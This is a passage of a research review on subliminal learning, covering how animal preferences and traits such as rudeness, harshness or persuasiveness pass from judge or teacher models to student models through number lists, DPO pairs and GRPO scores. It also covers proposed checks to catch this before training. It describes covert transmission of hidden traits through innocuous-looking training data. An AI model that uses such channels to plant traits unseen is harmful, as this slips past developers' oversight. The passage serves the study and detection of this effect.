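| OLMo | Qwen 7B | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen 7B | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen 7B | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen 7B | OLMo | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 7B | OLMo | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 7B | OLMo | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Cat | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Cat | 17.7% | 18.2% |

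The group concludes that traits don't transfer between models, but other fine-tuning results suggest that they can, weakly. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model, compared with 10,000 in the standard set-up of Blank and colleagues. The student then named cats only rarely, but before training it had not named them once in 1,000 answers. Tang and colleagues found some transfer in both directions between Pythia-160M and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. But weak transfer would leave the student at or slightly above its starting rate, so it can't explain why some rates fell by half or more.

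The trait data may have suppressed the trait, or training on any numbers from another model might have had the same effect. In the table, all the large falls were in animals that started above 8%, although two animals in that range did not fall. This fits the finding by Yanagisawa and colleagues that the rates for popular animals fluctuate most when a model trains on neutral numbers. Trained students may also name no animal, as when Qwen students answered "Qwen", which would lower every animal's rate.

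The clearest hint of a general effect comes from an experiment with tigers. Liu and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning of Qwen on numbers from a copy that favoured tigers, but added a penalty that kept the student's measured movement towards the trait near zero. The student's rate for tigers fell from 7.9% to 2.2%, close to the 2.6% for Qwen after training on OLMo's numbers. Since the penalty mostly blocked the trait's influence, something else about the training seems to have lowered the rate. The penalty itself could have caused part of the fall, though, and the same procedure raised the rate for dogs slightly, from 10.3% to 13.6%.

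Van der Weijden and colleagues found falls for elephants, dogs and tigers relative to control students trained on ordinary numbers from the same model. This points towards suppression, because a shift caused by number training in general should have affected the controls as well. But about 99% of the controls' answers were valid, compared with only about half for the students trained on trait data, and this difference could itself lower those students' rates. If a control names dogs in 10% of its answers, a student that names no animal in half of its answers will name dogs in only 5%, even if dogs make up the same share of the answers that do name an animal.

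Data from another model could also plausibly suppress a trait. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made Qwen's numbers less likely, on average over ten traits. Training OLMo to imitate those numbers might therefore push it away from the trait. This could explain the fall in OLMo's rate for tigers, but not the small rise for dogs. The group could check whether the same vectors also make neutral numbers from Qwen less likely. If they do, the effect would have little to do with the teacher's trait.

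The most useful control would be a Qwen student trained on numbers that OLMo generated without an animal prompt. If the student's rate for dogs fell from 10.1% to 5.5%, the dog-loving prompt would account for only 0.3 points of the 4.9-point fall. If the rate stayed at 10%, the prompt would account for nearly all of the fall. Tang and colleagues used such matched controls, but their main test counts only students that score above every control, so it can't detect suppression.

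Without training any more students, the group could check whether dogs also became less popular after training on cat data, because the Qwen students trained on cat, dog and tiger data all answered questions about their favourite animal. The group could also count how many of those answers named no animal.

Any of these comparisons would need several runs. The published intervals for the cross-model results cover only the variation among one student's answers. When teacher and student were both the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, six runs with cats averaged 67.7%, with a 95% interval from 49.0% to 86.4%, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points between runs. Runs that transfer little should vary less, but a fall of 5 points in a single run could still be partly chance.

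### The reference model's ranking in DPO

No comparable experiment has tested how steering effects predict transfer in DPO. But DPO's loss makes it depend on the student's prior in another way. The loss measures change relative to the reference model, so it can fall while the student still assigns the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) calculated how far the loss must fall before the ranking changes. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. The student ranks the chosen answer first only when ρ reaches c, which happens when the loss on that pair is at most

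−log σ(βc)

The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1. A nat is the unit of log-probability when using natural logarithms.

| c | How much likelier the rejected answer starts | Loss at which the ranking flips | Pair's weight at that point | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | equally likely | 0.693 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 nats | 55 times | 0.513 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10 nats | 22,000 times | 0.313 | 0.27 | 73% |
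| 40 nats | 2 × 10¹⁷ times | 0.018 | 0.018 | 98% |

A gap of 40 nats is not unusual for long answers, since a difference of 0.2 nats per token adds up to that over 200 tokens. By the time DPO has closed such a gap, the pair has less than a twentieth of its initial influence on training. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs whose rankings were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

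The last column comes from their formula for a perfectly trained student. If a share a of raters prefers the chosen answer, ideal training multiplies the odds of that answer over the rejected one by (a / (1 − a))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, about 98% of raters would have to agree to overcome a gap of 40 nats, so a judge with only a slight preference for a trait could not reverse such a ranking even with ideal training. Ordinary DPO usually has one label per pair and treats it as certain. This removes the limit in theory, but the pair's shrinking weight still slows the change.

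Chen and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data. In one Pythia run they detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when its loss on held-out data was lowest. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Finished models also ranked many pairs incorrectly. On a dataset with several raters per pair, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for length. The formula predicted that a perfectly trained model would rank about 99% correctly at a typical value of β.

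Better reference models only partly solve the problem. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how three versions of Llama-3-8B ranked the training pairs in UltraFeedback. Even a version already trained on preferences ranked the rejected answer higher in about 45% of pairs.

They call the resulting weakness of DPO "premature satisfaction". Suppose β is 1, and the rejected answer starts 3 nats ahead. When training has reduced its lead to 1 nat, ρ is 2 and the pair's weight is only 0.12, although the student still finds the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected answer:

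loss = −log σ(β · [student's margin − max(0, reference margin)])

The weight at the same point is then 0.73, so the pair keeps pushing the model even after the ranking flips. On general tests of instruction-following, HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. Yuan and colleagues did not test unintended traits. The change would presumably also push the student harder towards an unwanted trait when a judge chose answers the student was unlikely to give, because in those cases the student's prior weakens the push under DPO.

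A trait can transfer through small changes on thousands of pairs, even if the student still favours the rejected answer in many of them. In the invented number example, the chosen sequence "905, 31, 578" starts 4.7 nats behind the rejected one. Any increase in ρ on that pair moves the student towards the cat-loving judge's choices, even if it doesn't close the gap.

A model can learn to rank the preferred answer above the rejected one without reliably producing such answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained with DPO ranked the preferred answer first on nearly all the relevant training pairs, yet gave such answers to only a minority of new prompts. A model can correct a ranking by making the rejected answer less likely, with the lost probability going to outputs it already favoured. Chen and colleagues tracked ranking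 accuracy and win rate against other answers during a DPO run on Pythia-2.8B. Both rose early on, but as the model moved further from the reference model, its ranking accuracy kept improving while its win rate fell.

To test the role of the prior in DPO directly, researchers could take 16 or more animals, measure how strongly steering makes the student prefer each one, and then train the student with normal and swapped labels from a judge that loves that animal. If the label-dependent shift were largest for the animals where steering had the strongest effect, the explanation from supervised fine-tuning would extend to DPO. Researchers could also record how far the reference model favoured the rejected sequences in each dataset, since differences between datasets could weaken transfer for reasons unrelated to the animal. Including pandas would help test the conjecture that the model's existing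 preference for them left the judge with little signal to pass on.

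## A judge's scores in reinforcement learning, followed stage by stage

A judge's trait can show clearly in its scores and still fail to reach the student, and a test of the finished student can't show where the trait was lost. Kim and Choi measured the steps between the scores and the finished student. They used reinforcement learning, but part of their analysis carries over to DPO because both methods train the student by comparing answers to the same prompt.

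### Training students in pairs

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The student writes several answers to a prompt and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each answer's influence depends on its advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

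The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. For each prompt, a student wrote eight lists of invented words, or of numbers such as 0.42, under rules that excluded the names of the animals being tested. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. Unlike the judge in the DPO experiment on number sequences, it did not subtract a neutral score.

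Kim and Choi trained the students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts. One student might have an elephant-loving judge and the other a tiger-loving judge. After 80 training steps, the researchers compared the students' preference margins. The margin is the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 statements of preference. They defined transfer as half the difference between the two students' changes in this margin. Like the label-dependent shift, this measure excludes any change common to both students.

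Two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 settings. The researchers dropped two because fewer than half of the student's initial lists followed the rules.

### From scores to a change in preference

For one small training step, the change in a student's preference margin is approximately

change in margin ≈ learning rate × sum over lists of (advantage × k)

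Here k, the student's response to a list, is how much the margin rises when training makes that list more likely. It is the inner product of the gradient of the margin and the gradient of the list's log-probability.

Let g be half the difference between the elephant judge's advantage for a list and the tiger judge's. Subtracting one student's change from the other's and halving the result gives

transfer ≈ learning rate × sum over lists of (g × k)

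Since g averages zero within each group, this sum is proportional to the covariance between g and k. However strongly the judges disagree, the first step produces transfer only if their disagreement correlates with the student's response. Kim and Choi use this expression to divide the process into four stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | The judge's animal affects its scores | Whether scores differ more between judges with different animals than between versions of a judge with the same animal |
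| Absorption | The affected scores favour lists that move the student | Correlation between g and k before training |
| Transfer | The effect builds up during training | Half the difference between the paired students' changes in margin |
| Behaviour | The effect reaches the student's answers | Probabilities of complete answers, and answers the student actually writes |

In an invented example with three lists, a trait passes the first stage but fails at the second. The sample standard deviation of each judge's scores is 2.

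| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant judge's score | −20 | −22 | −24 |
| Tiger judge's score | −22 | −20 | −24 |
| Elephant judge's advantage | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tiger judge's advantage | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| g | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The label signal is clear, since the elephant judge favours A and the tiger judge favours B. The next table shows how three starting models that respond differently to the lists change when each is trained once with each judge. Changes are in units of the learning rate, and positive values are shifts towards elephants.

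| Starting model | k for A, B and C | Change with elephant judge | Change with tiger judge | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1, −1, 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Y | +1, +1, −2 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Z | −1, +1, 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Model X takes on its judge's preference, while model Z moves away from it. Model Y changes most, but none of that change is transferred from the judge. Both judges give low scores to list C, and making C less likely raises the preference for elephants. Someone who trained Y only with the elephant judge would wrongly conclude that the judge had passed on its preference for elephants.

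### How far the trait got

Emission was present in 45 of the 46 settings. The spread of score differences was larger between judges with different animals than between judges with the same animal, by about 40% for invented words and about 10% for numbers. The signal had little to do with the animals themselves. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, each animal prompt shifted the judge slightly towards larger or smaller numbers, in an order unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

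Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate, a threshold meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the findings to 5%. One more setting was at 5.6%, within their looser limit of 10%. All 18 results were in the judge's direction, and six came from number lists. A more conservative correction that allows for any kind of dependence between the settings leaves 10.

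The effects were small. Transfer averaged +0.035 over the 18 settings, so the odds of one animal's name against the other's were about 7% higher in one student than in its partner. In the setting with the most transfer, the odds were about 18% higher. Of the 28 settings without an established result, 11 had only eight pairs of students, so the experiment could have missed effects of this size in some of them.

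Two checks limit what we can conclude from the margin. It compares only two names, so it doesn't show which one changed. In one Qwen setting with elephants and tigers, the difference came from "tiger", while "elephant" did not stand out from ten other animals. In another, the Qwen student's early word lists often contained words such as "squishy" and "gooey", which the slug-loving judge rewarded more than the warbler-loving judge did. That clue was visible rather than hidden, but the other 17 results held without this setting.

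Absorption measured before training predicted transfer moderately well. Averaged over eight versions of each judge, it had a correlation of 0.49 with transfer across 35 settings. Because the transfer measurements were noisy, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.74. But the setting with the highest absorption, 0.42, had almost no transfer over 16 pairs. In another setting, the judges' scores showed no reliable trace of their animals at the start, but transfer still occurred because the trace appeared in the lists the student wrote later.

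Few of these shifts appeared in the students' written answers. The researchers sampled answers in 12 settings, and the students' choice of animal moved towards the judge's in two, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing 12 settings, and one came from a setting where transfer had not been established. In a third setting, the choice moved 0.6 points away from the judge's animal, although the preference margin had moved towards it.

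Part of the reason is that a model treats different forms of a name as different tokens. A direct answer usually begins with a capitalised singular such as "Warbler". In one Llama setting, training on the warbler judge's scores made this form more likely and the plural less likely, and the student's choices changed. With sloths and lemurs, transfer was about twice as large but did not extend to the capitalised singular, and the student's choices stayed the same.

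### Removing the difference between the judges

To test whether the judges' disagreement caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and rebuilt the reward from two parts:

reward = c + αs

The shared part, c, is the average of the two scores. The between-judge part, s, is the score from the student's own judge minus the other judge's score, divided by two. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary reward, and setting it to 0 gives both students the same reward. In a further test, evenly spaced ranks replaced the eight scores in each group. The table shows transfer in two Llama settings with sloths and lemurs, each with eight pairs of students.

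| Reward | Fine-tuned judges, words | Prompted judges, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | −0.034 | +0.004 |
| α = 1 (ordinary) | +0.073 | +0.089 |
| α = 2 | +0.118 | +0.045 |
| Ranks only | +0.060 | +0.095 |

Removing the between-judge part removed the transfer, while the students moved about as far from their starting model as before. This confirms that the paired comparison works, but the design nearly guaranteed it, because two students with the same starting weights, prompts and reward can differ only through chance in what they sample. Doubling the between-judge part is a more demanding test, because the transfer should roughly double if a simple causal account is right. The estimated transfer rose in one setting and fell in the other, and eight pairs were too few to distinguish either change from chance.

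The result for ranks is more useful for DPO, because a DPO label also records only which answer the judge preferred. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, and all eight pairs moved in the judge's direction in both settings. The trait can therefore be transmitted without the exact scores. But a full ranking of eight lists carries up to 15.3 bits of information, compared with 5.8 bits for choosing the best and the worst, so the test doesn't show how much of the ranking is needed.

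In the setting with prompted judges and numbers, the researchers also tried subtracting the starting model's log-probability from the judge's score. This is essentially the score that Magistrali and colleagues used to select DPO pairs. Transfer fell from +0.089 under the ordinary reward to +0.043, but was again in the judge's direction in all eight pairs. The student moved only about a sixth as far from its starting model, so in this setting, much of the movement under the ordinary reward was unnecessary for passing on the trait.

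### Judges from other models

Subliminal learning usually fails between models with different bases, as *Beyond Owls* (2026) also describes. To check at which stage it fails, Kim and Choi had Qwen judge the Llama student's lists and Llama judge the Qwen student's, and kept everything else the same.

The other family's judges emitted the trait in 45 of 46 settings, but transfer was not established in any of them. Transfer averaged +0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to +0.005), compared with +0.016 for judges built from the student's own model.

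The failure occurred at the absorption stage. A judge that prefers an animal tends to favour lists that would move its own underlying model towards that animal. The correlation between the judge's preference for a list and the list's effect on that model was about 0.17, both for the students' own judges and for judges from the other family. But the lists that move Llama are mostly not the ones that move Qwen, since the correlation between the two models' responses was only 0.04. The lists favoured by the other family's judge therefore did little to move the student towards the animal.

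Invented words were a small exception, because all the judges favoured the letters in their animal's name. Across the ten Qwen settings with words, those with more absorption under a Llama judge also had more transfer (correlation 0.84), but the amounts were too small to establish transfer in any single setting.

Larger judges did no better. In eight settings with established transfer, Kim and Choi replaced the judge with each of two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the student's own family and one from the other. None of the 16 combinations met their criterion. Average transfer was −0.007 with the same-family model and +0.012 with the other-family model, compared with +0.041 for the original judges. The figure for the original judges is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected settings where transfer had succeeded.

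This is partly reassuring for developers, who usually choose a judge much larger than the student, as LLM-jp did. But two models have little in common when the data are lists of made-up words and numbers. Pairs of ordinary answers did carry traits between model families in the experiments of Aden-Ali and colleagues.

### What sets the direction

A judge's stated preference doesn't fully determine which way the student moves. For judges with a system prompt, Kim and Choi could usually predict the direction at the start of training from two facts: which judge more strongly favoured lists associated with animal names in general, and which of the two names responds more when the student becomes more likely to name any animal.

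Suppose the elephant judge favours such lists more than the tiger judge does. Its student then becomes slightly more likely to name either animal. If the log-probability of "elephant" rises by 0.02 and that of "tiger" by 0.05, the margin moves 0.03 towards tigers, even though the judge prefers elephants. The name that starts out less likely usually rises more, because the other has less room to rise.

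This rule gave the correct sign of absorption in all six Llama settings with prompted judges and numbers, and in 48 of 66 possible animal pairs. It might also help explain why DPO barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's preference for pandas, though not why that preference rose in fine-tuning.

Correctly predicting the sign of absorption does not guarantee a correct prediction of the final result. In the Llama setting with elephants, tigers, prompted judges and numbers, absorption was −0.42 and the student moved away from the judge's animal by an average of 0.039, just short of the researchers' criterion. When the researchers reworded the judges' prompts without changing the preference, the movement disappeared, even though absorption had been negative under all eight wordings.

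Whether the prompt expressed love or hate for the animal also mattered less than one would expect. Kim and Choi changed "You love X" to "You hate X" and had the judges score the same number lists again. Across 12 animals, each animal's effect on the preference for larger or smaller numbers correlated at 0.86 between the two prompts in Llama and 0.75 in Qwen. Much of the label signal evidently came from simply mentioning the animal.

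They then trained students in six settings with three versions of the judge's prompt. Transfer occurred in five settings when the judge was told that it loved the animal, in three when it was told that it hated the animal, and in two when it was told only that it had read about the animal. In one Qwen setting with otters and beavers, transfer was +0.038 with the love prompt and +0.053 with the hate prompt, so the student moved towards the animal its judge had been told to hate. For Llama with sloths and lemurs, the figures were +0.089 and +0.016.

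A related test mentioned both animals to both judges. One prompt said "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other swapped the verbs. Emission fell to a fifth or less of its original level in the three settings tested. A developer therefore can't assume that telling a judge to dislike a trait will produce the opposite labels from telling it to like that trait. This applies most directly to text with no visible connection to the trait. When an answer is openly rude, telling the judge to like or dislike rudeness should affect its labels much more.

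### Judges that like rude, harsh or persuasive answers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that developers would care about more. One judge's system prompt told it to love being rude, and the other's told it to love being polite. Two more comparisons paired harsh with gentle and persuasive with neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the rules excluded both adjectives. Each of the 12 settings had 40 pairs of students.

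The next table gives the effect size d at step 80, which is the average transfer divided by its standard deviation across pairs. A positive value means movement towards rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Only the six values above 0.4 or below −0.4 are established.

| Judge's trait | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.57 |
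| Harsh | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.95 | +0.62 |
| Persuasive | +0.10 | +0.51 | +0.42 | −0.41 |

Four of the six established results were in the judge's direction and two were against it. The effect sizes measure how consistent the shift was across pairs, not how rude or harsh a student became. If transfer is normally distributed, a d of 0.95 means about 83% of pairs moved towards harshness, and a d of −0.57 means about 72% moved away from rudeness.

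The two reversals developed during training. The Qwen student with the persuasive judge and number lists had moved towards persuasiveness at steps 8 and 16, but by step 64 it had moved the other way. With the rude judge, the movement towards politeness was established from step 48 onwards. With 40 pairs of students, chance is a much less likely explanation for these reversals than for those under DPO, each of which came from a single pair.

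Different measures of the same students could give conflicting results. In the rude setting with numbers, the preference margin moved towards politeness, while the probabilities of longer answers moved towards rudeness at some points in training. The choices implied by those probabilities changed by at most 1 percentage point in any setting.

In these tests, the students described their own manner, for example by completing "I am" with one of the two adjectives. The tests did not measure whether the students became ruder or harsher in ordinary conversation. The results show that a judge can shift a student's self-description through lists of numbers, which is a reason to test the student's conversation as well.

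### What may carry over to DPO

The expression for one training step has a close counterpart in DPO. At the start, every pair has a weight of one half, so a small step changes the preference margin by approximately

change in margin ≈ learning rate × β/2 × sum over pairs of [k(chosen) − k(rejected)]

At this first step, a pair passes on the trait only if the chosen answer moves the student towards the trait more than the rejected answer does. If each judge's best list in the three-list example is the chosen answer and its worst is the rejected one, the differences in k equal the changes in the GRPO table, including +3 for model Y with either judge.

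Model Y also shows a limit of swapping labels. Exchanging chosen and rejected for the elephant judge would turn +3 into −3, a label-dependent shift of 3. This shows that the labels caused the change, but the tiger judge's labels would have had the same effect. Showing whether the trait itself mattered requires a second judge with a different trait. Subtracting a neutral judge's scores reduces this problem.

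*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO, like DPO, works by contrasting better answers with worse ones. With only two answers per group, one advantage is +1 and the other −1 however far apart the scores are, which makes the method an online version of DPO. In experiments, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16. The analysis assumes that answers are either right or wrong, so it doesn't show that a judge's slight preference would be preserved equally well in pairs.

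The largest difference between GRPO and DPO is that GRPO students write new answers at every step, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set. In one Qwen setting with elephants and tigers, the correlation between the judges' disagreement and the student's response fell from +0.31 to −0.10 as the student shifted towards smaller numbers. Changes in the lists it wrote accounted for 61 to 77% of this reversal. A single round of DPO on fixed pairs would avoid that cause, but a second round with new answers could bring it back. The student's response to a given answer can also change in either method.

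It is also unclear whether the effects would grow with more training. When Kim and Choi extended one setting to 160 steps at a constant learning rate, transfer peaked at +0.100 near step 48 and fell to +0.018 by the end. They tested only two students, both with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and van der Weijden and colleagues found that subliminal learning varied between models, traits and tasks. The judges scored lists by log-probability, and a judge that writes a verdict or a score from 1 to 10 might transmit less of its trait, or a different part of it.

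### Checking a judge before training

Kim and Choi propose using the early stages as a safety check. A developer would have the student write answers before training, then have the judge score them under prompts that describe a trait and its opposite. Measuring emission would show whether the trait affects the scores, and measuring absorption would show whether the affected scores are likely to shift this student's behaviour. The developer would also measure how strongly the student already favours one kind of answer, since a strong starting preference leaves little room for a visible change.

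In the experiments with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, these measurements helped predict what happened early in training. The three settings with the weakest absorption never showed transfer, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. But absorption was positive in both settings where the final shift went against the judge, so its sign was right for only four of the six established results at step 80.

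The check was also poor at predicting whether transfer would be established in the animal settings. A classifier based on absorption was right in 57% of them, while predicting failure every time would have been right in 61%. This was partly because the outcome depended on the number of student pairs and the noise between them, as well as on the size of the effect.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives another reason why an early prediction can be wrong, in this case about behaviour visible in the answers. Average rewards determine the direction of the behaviour change only while optimisation is weak. When it is strong, rare answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average and reverse the direction. A small sample of the starting model's answers might not include any of these rare answers.

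The proposed check of prompting a judge to favour rudeness shows what its scores would look like if it had that trait, but not whether it has the trait without the prompt, which is what a developer would usually want to know. A developer could compare the judge's ordinary scores with those it gives under the rudeness prompt, but would still have to name each trait in advance.

If the check raises a concern, Kim and Choi suggest replacing the judge or rewording its prompt. Absorption can help in choosing between fine-tuned judges. Across 48 combinations of judge and animal pair in Llama, those with higher absorption tended to produce more transfer (correlation 0.65). Absorption did not help in choosing a wording for prompted judges. The researchers trained students for 12 pairs of animals under the wordings with the highest and lowest absorption, and the high-absorption wording produced more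 transfer for only three pairs.

For DPO, the training pairs exist before training starts, so a developer can check them first. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, developed a way to check supervised fine-tuning data without a training run. They averaged the base model's internal activations over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to the activations while the model answered test questions, and measured how its answers changed. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of the time Qwen3-14B named each favourite when the data carried a hidden preference for it.

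| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the direction correctly in three cases, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York City, where the rate collapsed. Ordinary data without the hidden preference also reduced the New York City rate, to 0.8%, so the preference probably had little to do with that collapse. Wang and colleagues selected the best result from a range of multipliers, but a developer checking a new dataset would have to choose one before knowing the outcome.

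The method would need to change to work on preference pairs. An average over both answers stays the same when the labels are swapped, so it couldn't distinguish a dataset that installs a trait from one that suppresses it. Averaging the difference between the chosen and rejected answers would keep the direction of the labels.
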